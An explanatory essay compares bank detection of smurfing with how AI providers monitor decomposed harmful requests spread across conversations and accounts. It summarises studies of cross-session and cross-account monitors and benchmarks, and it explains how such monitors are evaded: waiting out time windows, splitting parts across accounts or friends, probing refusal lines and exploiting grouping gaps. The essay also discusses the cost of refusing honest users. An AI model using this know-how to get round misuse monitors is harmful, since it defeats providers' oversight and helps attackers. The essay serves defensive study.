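Firmer figures from the IRS's criminal investigators show that 11.7 percent of their new investigations in fiscal year 2025 began with a report filed under the Bank Secrecy Act. Of those, 89.3 percent began with a SAR, so SARs started about one in ten new investigations. The investigators also found at least one report on the main subject in 88.6 percent of new cases, but that is weaker evidence that the reports are useful, because a report can exist without helping anyone.

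Much of the disagreement depends on how investigators use suspicious activity reports. If they read them as tips, every weak report takes time away from a better one, as Takáts feared. If they search the reports for someone they already suspect, an extra million reports about other people barely slows them down. Investigators do both, so over-reporting is probably less harmful than the simple model implies. But it still takes bank staff's time and puts innocent customers in a government database without their knowledge.

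### Finding smurfs in a network

The rules described so far apply to one customer at a time, so a smurf who makes a single $4,000 deposit may look ordinary. But the organizer usually wants the money back in one place, and collecting it can leave a trail. The FFIEC's warning signs include a customer who puts money into several accounts, usually less than $3,000 at a time, then combines it in a master account and sends it abroad. When the accounts belong to different people, a bank can look for the same pattern in its transfer records.

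Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *GARG-AML against Smurfing*, give each account a score for how closely its surroundings resemble a smurfing scheme. In the simplest scheme, account A sends money to B, C and D, who all pass it on to E. The smurfs don't deal with each other, and A never pays E directly. The method treats transfers as links between accounts and ignores their amounts and dates. It works as follows:

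1. An algorithm sorts the accounts into communities that deal mostly with each other. The method drops links between communities to keep the calculation manageable.
2. For the account it is scoring, the method lists the direct counterparties, then the other accounts that those counterparties deal with. For A, the first list is B, C and D, and the second is E.
3. It calculates x, the share of possible links between the two lists that actually exist.
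4. It calculates y, the share of possible links within the lists that exist.
5. The score is x − y, which lies between −1 and 1.

In the simple scheme, all three smurfs are linked to E and none are linked to each other, so x is 1, y is 0 and A scores 1. If B and C also pay each other, one of the three possible links among the smurfs exists, and A's score falls to about 0.67. In an example from the paper, an ordinary account in a small random network scores about −0.06. An analyst can see why an account scored highly, which helps when writing a SAR. To improve accuracy, Deprez and colleagues also trained decision trees, which learn from labeled examples, on the scores of each account and its neighbors.

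All the test data were synthetic. The researchers planted smurfing schemes in 66 artificial networks, then used two sets of simulated bank transactions from IBM, the larger of which had about 2 million accounts and 176 million transactions. On the artificial networks, 54 percent of the accounts with a score above 0.5 belonged to a planted scheme. With a decision tree, 94 percent of flagged accounts did. The smallest networks inflated these averages, because between 40 and 74 percent of all their accounts belonged to a scheme. The decision tree's figure was only 33 percent for schemes that used existing accounts, whose ordinary transactions helped hide the smurfing.

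The IBM data provide a more realistic test because launderers are rare in them. In the smaller set, about 0.4 percent of the 515,080 accounts counted as launderers, meaning that more than a tenth of their transactions were part of laundering. Of the 1,000 accounts with the highest scores, 16 were launderers. The best version with decision trees found 175 in its top 1,000, and GraphSAGE, a neural network that also had information such as amounts and currencies, found 717. On the larger set, the best version with decision trees found 38 and GraphSAGE found 480.

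GraphSAGE's advantage would be hard to reproduce at a real bank because the model doesn't explain its choices and needs many accounts with reliable labels. Tariq and colleagues consider real laundering labels too scarce and subjective for this kind of training. Their method, ReDiRect, looks for unusual groups of accounts without using labels. They tested it on real data from Libra Internet Bank covering 385,100 accounts, 600 of which were marked as anomalous because they had alerts. The 1 percent of accounts that ReDiRect ranked as most suspicious included 79 percent of those with alerts, so about one in eight of the flagged accounts had an alert. An alert doesn't establish that anyone laundered money, so ReDiRect's success at finding laundering may be higher or lower than these figures suggest.

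Results from simulations can also mislead because launderers are too common in them. In *AMLgentex* (2025), a simulation that spreads laundering schemes across several institutions, 1,850 of 100,000 accounts launder money. If a rule caught 90 percent of launderers and flagged 2 percent of everyone else, about 46 percent of the accounts it flagged would be launderers. In the earlier example, where offenders were 1 in 1,000, the figure was 4 percent.

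Cash makes deliberate splitting even harder to tell from ordinary behaviour. When an organizer hands banknotes to five friends, the handover leaves no record, so the bank sees only the later payments from five accounts into one. The account of a landlord who collects rent from five tenants looks much the same.

### Smurfs at several banks

If each friend uses a different bank, no bank sees the whole scheme. Suppose five friends each deposit $9,000 in cash and transfer it to the organizer's account at a sixth bank. Each of their banks sees one deposit and one transfer. The sixth bank sees five transfers but no cash, and it may not know that the money began as cash.

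Deprez and colleagues measured how much this hides in the smaller IBM set. On average, the largest simulated bank could see only 7 percent of the accounts within two steps of its customers, while the 50 largest banks together could see 42 percent. Pooling records revealed much more of the network, but the experiment does not show that it improved detection. For the largest bank, the scores gave no reliable signal even with the full network available. For the group of 50, they were modestly better than chance whether or not the researchers hid the other banks' records. The simulation was also unrealistic because half of its 30,528 banks had four customers or fewer.

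Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 allows registered American financial institutions to share information to identify money laundering or terrorist activity. In the example, the sixth bank could ask the other five where the transferred money came from. If they replied that each transfer followed a cash deposit of $9,000, the sixth bank would have good reason to suspect smurfing. The banks could then file a joint SAR, with the same legal protection as for an ordinary one.

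More than 7,200 institutions had registered to share information under section 314(b) by fiscal year 2025, up from about 6,100 a year earlier. They included about 4,500 banks and other deposit-taking institutions but only 380 money services businesses, although such businesses filed about a quarter of all suspicious activity reports (SARs). Some 65,480 SARs, about 1.4 percent of the total, mentioned 314(b) sharing. That figure understates use of the program if banks also share information that clears a customer, because no SAR follows.

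Sharing under section 314(b) usually depends on someone becoming suspicious first. A bank that sees one customer deposit $9,000 and send it elsewhere has little reason to contact anyone. The sixth bank is more likely to become suspicious, but the organizer can make this less likely by having the friends pay into different accounts, or withdraw the money and hand it back in cash. Banks could search all their records together without waiting for a suspicion, but this would intrude much more on customers' privacy. Cryptographic methods might let them do this without revealing the records to each other, but Tariq and colleagues think these methods are not yet mature enough for large-scale use. Deprez and colleagues suggest federated learning, in which institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. It would need adapting, because the relevant links are between customers of different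 banks.

Law enforcement agencies can search more widely under a companion provision, section 314(a). Through FinCEN, they can ask financial institutions across the country whether a particular suspect has accounts or transactions with them. In fiscal year 2025, agencies made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. A request can reveal one person's accounts at many banks, but the agency must already have credible evidence against that person, and a search for one smurf will not reveal the names of the others.

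## Adding up requests to an AI assistant

A bank knows how much money a customer deposits, even if it doesn't know whose money it is. A company that runs an AI assistant has no unit as simple as dollars or grams for adding up requests. Before it can treat several requests as one, it has to decide what to count, over what period, and what total is too much.

### Parts that combine

The cash rule needs only a total because dollars are interchangeable, but the parts of a task differ, and the task may need all of them. Suppose the pupil who wants an essay on the First World War needs an outline, an opening, two paragraphs on causes and a conclusion. Five requests, one for each part, would produce the whole essay, while a hundred requests for openings would produce only one of the five parts. A cap on the number of requests would stop a pupil who asked for a hundred openings but miss one who asked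 for each part once.

It makes more sense to count distinct parts. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) built a detector that does this for each user. Experts first list the parts that each harmful task requires. After every session (a separate conversation with the assistant), a language model reads the assistant's answers and marks each listed part with a 1 if the session produced it and a 0 if not. The detector then merges the user's sessions with a logical OR, so a part stays at 1 once any session has produced it, and a repeat, such as a second opening, doesn't add to the count. The detector flags the user when the merged record covers a chosen fraction of the parts of any listed task.

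Isak and Dressman compared this detector with two others on 336 scenarios, drawing some of the harmless material from real ChatGPT conversations.

| What the detector does | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Judges a user's 20 most suspicious messages together | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Counts distinct parts across sessions | 75.0% | about 95% |

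Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions, and counting parts added only a little. The advantage of counting parts was clearer when a user's history contained many copies of the same material. With 25 copies, the share of attacks caught by the detector that kept 20 messages fell from 59 to 43 percent, because the copies took the place of other evidence. The parts detector's share fell less, from 73 to 66 percent.

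This detector misses any harmful task that nobody has broken down in advance. The experts must also decide what fraction of the parts should trigger a flag. A flag that requires all five parts comes when the user already has everything, but one that requires only three will catch some honest people who wanted those three for another reason.

The order of requests can matter too, whereas deposits add up to the same total in any order. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) examines picture stories in which each image is harmless but the sequence is hateful. It recommends that providers keep a user's inputs in order and judge their accumulated meaning before generating the next image.

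### How long an answer counts

A buyer's medicine allowance comes back after 30 days, which is reasonable because households use up their tablets. An assistant's answer isn't used up in this way, so a pupil who saves an outline in September can still use it in May. Whatever time window a provider chooses for adding up requests, a patient user can wait until earlier requests drop out of it, much as Dana avoids a report by making one deposit on Tuesday and another on Wednesday. Isak and Dressman's detector has no window and keeps each part on the user's record permanently.

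A permanent record is a problem because honest users accumulate parts too. Suppose a task has five parts, and an honest user has a 10 percent chance each year of asking for any given one, independently of the others. About 0.9 percent of honest users will have asked for at least three parts after one year, and about 13 percent after three years. The true figure could be higher, because people who ask for one part often have an ordinary interest in the rest.

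*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in tests of a monitor that compares requests from many accounts. Ambiguous examples stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused many false positives.

A short window is less of a weakness when the actions in a harmful task must follow one another. Someone breaking into a computer network usually has to finish before the owner notices or changes the system, so requests from the past few days may be enough to reveal the attempt. The same window would offer little protection against someone collecting information to use next year. A provider could reasonably keep different kinds of evidence for different periods, although a longer record of what people have asked also intrudes more on their privacy.

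### A line that nobody publishes

Banks can look for deposits just below the $10,000 threshold, which is public. An AI assistant's refusals depend on the wording, the context and the model, so users have to try requests to learn which ones it will refuse, and there is no equivalent range of requests to search.

An unpublished line does not stay secret for long, because each answer or refusal gives the user some information about where it is. Sun and colleagues found that an attacker could learn from these replies alone which requests would pass.

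Honest users have to guess too. Someone who rewords a refused request may only think the assistant misunderstood. Repeated rewording is worth recording, but it is much weaker evidence of purpose than reducing a deposit after hearing about the reporting rule.

### What a provider can see

Within a conversation, an assistant works from the messages so far. A new conversation normally starts without them, unless the product has a memory feature. The provider can combine all the conversations on one account and compare conversations from different accounts. Like a bank, though, it can't see what its customers do with its competitors.

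Isak and Dressman measured how much attackers gain from starting new conversations. They gave nine models the parts of two harmful tasks in a single message, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate conversations. An attempt counted as a success if it produced at least half the items on the task's checklist. The average success rate was 18.7 percent with a single message, 26 percent within one conversation and 37.4 percent across separate conversations. Splitting made no meaningful difference for two models, and two tasks are too few to say how often splitting works in general.

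Attackers have already split work this way outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used the company's assistant, Claude, against roughly 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. Each task the group gave Claude looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic writes that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, and Brown and colleagues say the company identified the misuse by joining evidence from separate sessions. Investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they found them.

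The case shows that linking sessions can expose a split attack, although here some of the break-ins had already succeeded. The group was also easier to notice than most would be, because at its peak it made thousands of requests, several per second. Someone collecting five answers over a year would leave much less evidence.

### Running judgments within a conversation

A monitor that sees only one conversation can catch a decomposed request if all the parts arrive in that conversation. In 2025 Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a lightweight monitor that rereads the conversation after each new message and judges the requests together. They also created DecomposedHarm, a collection of harmful tasks divided into harmless-looking steps, and found that unrelated harmless requests among the steps made the attacks harder to recognize. Later researchers have used DecomposedHarm to test other monitors.

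A monitor that scores each message separately needs a way to combine the scores, and the obvious method, a weighted average, can miss attacks. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tested this method on nine handwritten attacks. In five of them, every message from the user matched a suspicious pattern, yet the averages fell between 0.3 and 0.5, below the 0.7 needed for a flag. Ten moderately suspicious messages have the same average as one. The paper's alternative starts with the score of the most suspicious message and adds to it if suspicious messages persist or are of several kinds.

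Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, look for completion instead of a high score. Before the assistant gives an answer, their system checks whether that answer, together with everything earlier in the conversation, would be enough to enable harm. The aim is to find the first such answer. For the pupil's essay, that would be the answer that supplies the last missing part, whichever part it was.

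A monitor's suspicion can fall as well as rise during a conversation. TrajSafe, the monitor in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), chooses a response at every turn. In one example, a user alternates between asking about covert surveillance and about legitimate parental controls. The monitor intervenes on the two covert requests but not on the other three. This is a single example that the researchers chose to illustrate the system, but it shows a flexibility that a running total of grams lacks.

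Providers must also choose how suspicious a conversation has to be before they stop it. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, start from the share of attacks that the provider wants to stop and work backward to the threshold. Their method works as follows:

1. The provider collects n conversations in which people try to obtain harmful answers, and labels the point at which each becomes harmful.
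2. A scoring system gives every conversation a safety score after each turn. A low score means that an attack is likely.
3. The provider chooses γ, the share of attacks to stop before the user receives a harmful answer.
4. It sets the threshold at the lowest score that would have stopped at least (n + 1)γ of the n attacks in time.
5. In use, the system ends any conversation whose score falls to the threshold.

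With 199 sample attacks and a target of 90 percent, the threshold must stop at least 180 of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that the system then has at least a 90 percent chance of stopping a new attack in time, however good or bad the scoring is. The proof assumes that new attacks come from the same source as the sample, so the guarantee does not cover attackers who study the system and change their methods.

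Enforcing this guarantee burdens honest users. If the scoring is poor, the threshold has to be so strict that it ends many harmless conversations, and better scoring reduces that number. The guarantee itself doesn't limit how many harmless conversations are ended, since a system that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it.

Another obstacle is that a second language model that reads everything is slow and expensive. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small classifier on the assistant's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The classifier updates its classification with every token, or piece of a word. The team set it to flag no more than 5 percent of harmless sample conversations. It then caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 percent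 for a monitor that read the text. With 64 people using the assistant at once, and an extra processor to run the classifier, output slowed by only 0.6 percent.

### Catching harm at the right time

Researchers have usually measured whether a monitor flags a harmful conversation at any point. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) also measures when the first flag occurs. For each harmful conversation, it defines a harm window that opens when the assistant first commits to doing something harmful and closes when the assistant carries out the overall goal. A monitor earns credit only if its first flag falls within that window.

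The benchmark contains about 6,200 conversations between a user and an assistant that can use tools such as email. The harmful conversations with decomposed requests come from DecomposedHarm, and each has between three and thirteen steps. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor setups and allowed each to flag up to 10 percent of harmless conversations. These are the results for four of them on decomposed requests, all using the same underlying model:

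| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The user's requests together, with the whole conversation | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The assistant's current action, with the whole conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Relevant passages that the monitor first extracts | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Reading the whole conversation helps a monitor detect attacks. The monitor that judges requests together, as Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed, flags the most attacks but has the worst timing. Nearly all the mistimed flags in these tests came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

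An early flag still prevents the harm, so it is much better than a late one. But honest users also ask for help with preparatory steps, so a provider that acts on those steps is refusing people on weak evidence. Part of the poor timing comes from the scoring rule. The monitor that judges requests often flags the user's message just before the window opens. When Pramod and colleagues adjusted for this, that monitor did about as well as the one that judges actions.

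The benchmark also includes conversations in which the assistant refuses the harmful request. With most models, even monitors that judge the assistant's actions flagged between 28 and 48 percent of these conversations, although the assistant had done nothing harmful. Such flags could still help a provider find attackers, but they are false alarms if the goal is to stop harmful answers.

Another set of conversations tests an attack in which the harmful instruction is in something the assistant reads, such as an email. Here the monitor that checks the user's requests did little better than chance, while the one that checks the assistant's actions separated harmful from harmless conversations almost perfectly.

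These results come from artificial conversations. One model wrote all the assistant's messages and simulated its tools, and another decided where the harm windows opened in the conversations with decomposed requests. In a check on 40 conversations, two models placed the opening at exactly the same message only 67.5 percent of the time. Pramod and colleagues also chose the best threshold after seeing the test results. When they fixed it beforehand, the share of well-timed flags on decomposed requests fell by about 12 percentage points on average. Allowing 10 percent false positives is also generous, since it would mean up to 100,000 flags per million harmless conversations.

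### A monitor across accounts

A monitor that checks one conversation at a time has little evidence to go on when the parts of a request arrive through different accounts. Brown and colleagues built an attack of this kind and found that, at modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation but only about a fifth of those spread across accounts. The attack also let a weaker model solve 37 to 40 percent of a set of difficult security exercises, none of which it could solve alone, with help from a stronger model that was never given the full task.

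Their cross-account monitor has four steps:

1. **Score.** A single-conversation monitor reads each new request with its conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. **Group.** The system converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares this with the center of each existing group and adds the request to the closest one. If none is close enough, it starts a new group.
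3. **Accumulate.** Each group keeps its most suspicious requests, whichever accounts they came from, and discards copies. The group is ready for review when its highest scores add up to more than a set threshold and enough of them are suspicious individually.
4. **Escalate.** A language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones in the group. It judges whether they belong to one attack, and the system allows or refuses the new request. A request with a high enough score of its own also goes to this review.

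Suppose the system reviews a group when its three highest scores total more than 1.2. Requests from three accounts score 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5. None would attract much attention alone, but together they total 1.35, so the language model reads them side by side.

The monitor therefore adds up suspicion across requests and uses the total only to choose which ones the language model examines. The model then judges whether those requests fit together, but unlike a bank employee reviewing an alert, it can't ask anyone for an explanation.

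The first three steps take little computation because the system compares a new request with the centers of the groups instead of with every earlier conversation. The added delay is negligible for about 99 percent of traffic, and only requests that go to the final review take noticeably longer.

Grouping requests by meaning also makes the monitor less dependent on knowing which accounts belong to the same person, because a request stays in its group even if it comes from a new account. But strangers with similar interests can end up in the same group, and their requests then count as evidence against one another. For example, students taking the same security course might look like coordinated attackers.

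### What the cross-account monitor caught

Brown and colleagues hid their attacks in simulated traffic made from records of coding assistants and web use. They counted a campaign, meaning all the conversations in one attack, as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request. A harmless conversation counted as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
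|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Single-conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single-conversation | 55% | 1.47% |

When harmless conversations outnumbered attack conversations 100 to 1, looking across accounts caught about 11 more campaigns in every 100 without refusing more honest users, but it still missed about a third of campaigns.

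A false-positive rate of 1.47 percent means refusing something in 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. The simulation has 10,000 attack conversations for every million harmless ones, but real attacks are probably much rarer. If there were only 100 per million and the monitor flagged them all, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations would be part of an attack, for the same reason that most of a bank's alerts are wrong.

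To catch 85 percent of campaigns, the cross-account monitor had a false-positive rate of 4.30 percent and the single-conversation monitor 9.01 percent. Per million harmless conversations, the cross-account monitor would cause 43,000 refusals instead of 90,100, though a provider might consider both figures unacceptable.

The cross-account monitor also stopped attacks sooner. Among the slowest detections, attackers got through about 25 harmful steps, which could still do a lot of damage, before it refused one. The comparable figure was 37 for a single-conversation monitor that caught fewer campaigns.

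These figures might not carry over to a real service. The monitor's advantage narrowed as the harmless traffic grew, and large providers have far more of it than the simulation did. The researchers treated security exercises as forbidden to have something realistic to detect, although many people do them legitimately. Both monitors relied on a small model from April 2025. Newer models might do better, but attackers can use them too.

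Six testers with full access to the monitor's scores and groups then spent two months trying to defeat it. They made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. Besides the false positives from old examples, they found that related requests could land in neighboring groups, which delayed the review. Brown and colleagues responded by comparing each request with several related groups, removing copies and showing the reviewing model only the most suspicious examples.

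The testers also found that the monitor caught ordinary attempts to talk an assistant out of its rules, because people reused variations of them under different accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within one conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then leveled off. Brown and colleagues conclude that the monitor helps but does not solve the problem, since a determined attacker can still hide enough evidence to complete part of a task.

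Grouping by meaning is least reliable when the parts of a task have little in common. To address this, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, trained a system on thousands of decomposed harmful tasks to place parts with the same aim close together, even if their subjects differ. A second, untrained comparison keeps it from grouping honest users who only share a topic. TwinGate uses no account or session data. On tasks not in its training data, it recognized more than 76 percent of harmful aims with a false-positive rate below 0.2 percent.

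That rate is far lower than the 1.47 percent Brown and colleagues reported, but the two are not directly comparable, because TwinGate judges single requests in a continuous stream, whereas they counted whole conversations. If each request in a harmless ten-request conversation has a 0.2 percent chance of a false flag, about 2 percent of such conversations will contain at least one.

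## When the provider cannot connect the accounts

A monitor that compares accounts, like the one Brown and colleagues built, has to infer which requests belong together. That inference can be wrong even if the monitor interprets every request correctly, because the harm depends on who receives the answers. Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways of grouping requests. A linkable group contains the requests that a service can link using its own records, such as accounts, timing and network details. An access coalition contains the requests whose answers reach the same person, or people who pool what they receive.

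Suppose a school's assistant lets pupils open accounts without giving their names. One evening, it receives requests from three new accounts about the First World War essay: one for an outline, one for an opening and one for a paragraph on the alliances. The requests may come from three classmates who are each stuck on a different part, or from one pupil, Leo, who opened all three accounts and will paste the answers together. The wording, times and account histories could be identical in both cases. If the assistant refuses the last request, it either keeps Leo from completing his essay or turns away a pupil who wanted help with one paragraph, and the provider can't tell which.

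Shared accounts cause the opposite mistake, where the provider treats several people as one. If three sisters use one family account and each asks about a different part of an essay, the record looks like one pupil assembling the whole essay.

Sun and colleagues prove that further analysis of identical records can't separate the two cases. A better classifier, a second language model or a reading of the assistant's internal activations would give the same result for Leo as for the classmates, because the input is the same. Unless Leo carelessly sends all three requests from one computer within a minute, the provider needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a school login that gives each pupil one account, or the essay he hands in.

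### The cost of refusing without knowing

The provider can still stop Leo if it is willing to refuse some of his classmates too. Suppose that, besides Leo's requests, the assistant receives 20 honest requests for an outline, 12 for an opening and 30 for a paragraph on the alliances. Leo needs every part, so the provider can be sure of stopping him by refusing all requests for any one part. Refusing all 13 requests for an opening turns away the fewest honest pupils, 12. If that is too many, the provider can toss a coin and refuse the openings only on heads. It then turns away six honest pupils on average, and Leo gets his essay half the time.

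Under the assumptions Sun and colleagues make, no method does better than this. For each forbidden task, they take the part that the fewest honest users ask for and count those users' requests, which gives 12 for the essay. Adding up these counts over all tasks gives D, the number of benign requests the service must block to stop every attack. If B is the number it expects to block, the lowest attack success it can achieve is

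max(0, 1 − B/D).

Attack success here means the attacker's chance of completing whichever task the service protects least.

The formula assumes that the attacker chooses every request and account in advance, tries each part once and can't get the parts elsewhere. It also assumes that each benign request matches only one part of one task, and that the service knows exactly what every request would supply. Real services don't know this, so in that respect the formula describes a best case for the service. Most importantly, it assumes that nothing in the service's records distinguishes the attacker's request from benign requests for the same part.

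Sun and colleagues measured this trade-off using 91 programming tasks that commercial models refuse to do. The tasks require 365 pieces of functionality, for which they collected 11,393 benign requests. Stopping every attack means blocking 1,998 of those requests, or 17.54 percent. Halving attack success means blocking 999, about 8.8 percent. A service could stop half the tasks by blocking only 5.76 percent if it focused on the tasks with the fewest benign requests, but an attacker could then complete any of the other tasks.

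The cost would be somewhat lower if different tasks needed the same pieces, because one refusal could disrupt several of them. When Sun and colleagues made 80 percent of the pieces shared, full protection cost 13.41 percent.

These percentages count only benign requests for the same functionality that attackers want. In one of the simulations, such requests made up about 0.06 percent of benign traffic, so a defense that blocked a quarter of them would have blocked only about 155 of every million benign requests. Sun and colleagues warn that counting refusals as a share of all benign traffic can make a defense look less harmful to legitimate users than it is. A provider might well accept 155 refusals in a million, but they would fall on a small group, such as people who write security software, who would have a quarter of their relevant requests refused.

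### When honest users return

Protection burdens honest users much less if they keep returning through accounts that the service recognizes. The service can then choose one part of each task and refuse it only when it is an account's first request. This rule resembles the Treasury's proposed allowance for long-standing bank customers. It blocks an attacker who opens a new account for each part, but not a regular user whose account has already made other requests.

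Sun and colleagues tested two extreme arrangements of the same benign requests. When all the benign requests for a given part came through one stable, recognizable group, the service could stop every attack by blocking about 0.80 percent of benign requests. When honest users arrived through new accounts every time, it had to block 17.54 percent. Across 800 random arrangements between these extremes, a service that blocked 1 percent of benign requests typically left attackers with an 80 percent chance of success. Recognizable accounts help less when attackers can retry. With 1 percent of benign requests blocked, attack success in the arrangement most favorable to the service rises from zero to 37 percent if attackers can try each part twice, and to 92 percent if they can try 16 times.

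Another test shows how much depends on grouping. Sun and colleagues gave a monitor perfect information about what each request would supply and varied how it kept its tally. They compared the results with those of a hypothetical monitor that also had information about where the answers went.

| How the monitor adds up answers | Attacks that succeed | Benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each linkable group | 100% | 0% |
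| Together for all users | 0% | 22.34% |
| By who actually receives them | 0% | 0% |

Eight practical monitors, including adaptations of Brown and colleagues' system and of TwinGate, had to identify the parts of a decomposed request on their own. Sun and colleagues allowed each monitor to block at most 1 percent of benign requests for the same functionality and 0.5 percent of other traffic. On new kinds of tasks, every monitor that stayed within both limits let at least 99 percent of attacks succeed. The original systems might do better, because the adapted monitors received only requests and four of them relied on the same small language model.

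All the measurements come from synthetic tasks that a computer can check automatically and benign requests written by language models. No public data show which users of an assistant pool their answers, so Sun and colleagues can't say how common these attacks are or how many honest users return through familiar accounts. The 17.54 percent figure would change with a different set of requests. The argument about identical records, which doesn't depend on data, is the stronger part of the work.

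### Linking accounts to people

Sun and colleagues suggest that a service could avoid the trade-off by linking identities reliably, making new identities expensive, or limiting some capabilities to authorized users. AI companies already do each of these to some extent.

Companies can sometimes link accounts without asking for identity documents. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The volume also stood out. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, about 670 each on average, and variations of one prompt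 could arrive tens of thousands of times.

The laboratories reached Claude through companies that resell access. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Even if Anthropic had linked all these accounts to the reseller, it would not have known which customer received which answer.

A government ID offers a firmer link. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may have to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities or during security checks. They need a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an identity-checking company, collects and holds the images. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said in June 2026 that the checks in an updated privacy policy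 concerned a small number of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and would give them a way to appeal. OpenAI also asks some users for a copy of a government ID and makes no exceptions, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*.

Checking only flagged accounts does little against decomposed requests, because the attacker tries to keep each account from looking suspicious. Leo would never be checked. To connect his three accounts, the provider would have to verify everyone, or at least everyone who asks for a listed part, and then compare the documents across accounts.

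Checks on that scale would be a serious intrusion. They would attach a legal name to everything a person asks, including questions about an illness or a violent partner. They would also create large collections of identity documents. Geudens argues in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* that mandatory customer checks create targets for thieves, and cites the November 2026 theft of data on about 1.2 million people from a contractor serving Belgian recycling centers. That contractor was not involved in AI, but a company that holds millions of passport scans would be a more attractive target.

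Anthropic says it uses the documents only to confirm users' identities and never to train its models, but users have criticized Persona's data retention policies. Privacy-preserving credentials, which Sun and colleagues mention, might reduce the problem by letting people prove they hold only one account without revealing their names. Someone would still have to check each person's identity before issuing the credential.

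Identity checks also exclude people. Anthropic does not accept digital IDs, photocopies, student cards or temporary paper documents, so a person waiting for a replacement license may have no acceptable ID. In October 2026, Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they had lost their Claude accounts after identity checks, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

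A determined attacker can get around the checks with other people's identities. A live selfie makes a stolen passport harder to use, but it can't stop a willing stranger from passing the check and then renting out the account. Leo doesn't need to pay anyone if two friends will each ask for one part and send him the answers. This is smurfing, and the provider's records would accurately show three real people who each used one account to ask for one part.

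### Making new accounts expensive

A provider that can't tell who is behind a new account can still make the account harder to obtain. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced identity checks for organizations that want to use its more advanced models through its API, the interface for software. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, one document can verify only one organization in 90 days, so someone who wants five verified organizations within that period needs documents from five people. After the laboratories' campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

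Expensive accounts deter bulk users far more than people with one decomposed task. A group buying cold medicine needs more identities for every extra gram, but a person splitting a task needs only enough accounts to keep each one from looking suspicious. Suppose a service flags any account that has received three parts of a five-part task. An attacker can avoid this with three accounts by getting two parts through each of the first two and one through the third. If each account costs $50 to set up, the attacker pays $150, whereas a laboratory that needs 24,000 accounts pays $1.2 million.

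The expense is more useful against repeated attempts. If the service closes an account after a refusal, the attacker must spend another $50 and some time on every new attempt. That would preserve part of the advantage a service gains from recognizing regular users. But closing accounts would also punish honest people who happened to ask for the wrong thing on their first visit, and a high price for new accounts would keep out students and others with little money.

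### Access for vetted users

A provider can also reserve its most sensitive capabilities for people it has approved. Approval, like a prescription for pseudoephedrine, depends on a judgment about the person's need, so the provider doesn't have to work out a running total for every stranger.

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a program with automated identity checks. In April it added further levels for people who could show they worked in cyber defense, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The program, now called Daybreak Access, has tiers named Blue and Red. Applicants may have to describe their organization and the defensive work they want to do. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists identity, risk and intended use among the factors in its decisions, and says approval is not automatic.

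Anthropic's counterpart is the Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*, security professionals may need it if Claude blocks legitimate work, such as checking that a software flaw is exploitable or running an authorized test attack. Applicants must describe their work, supply details for verification and attest to certain security measures, according to Anthropic's help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*.

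Vetting could greatly reduce the number of honest people a service has to refuse. Suppose approved users make 90 percent of the 1,998 benign requests that Sun and colleagues' ideal service would have to block. The service could allow those requests and refuse the other 200, or about 1.8 percent of all 11,393 benign requests instead of 17.54 percent. Every attack by an unapproved user would still fail.

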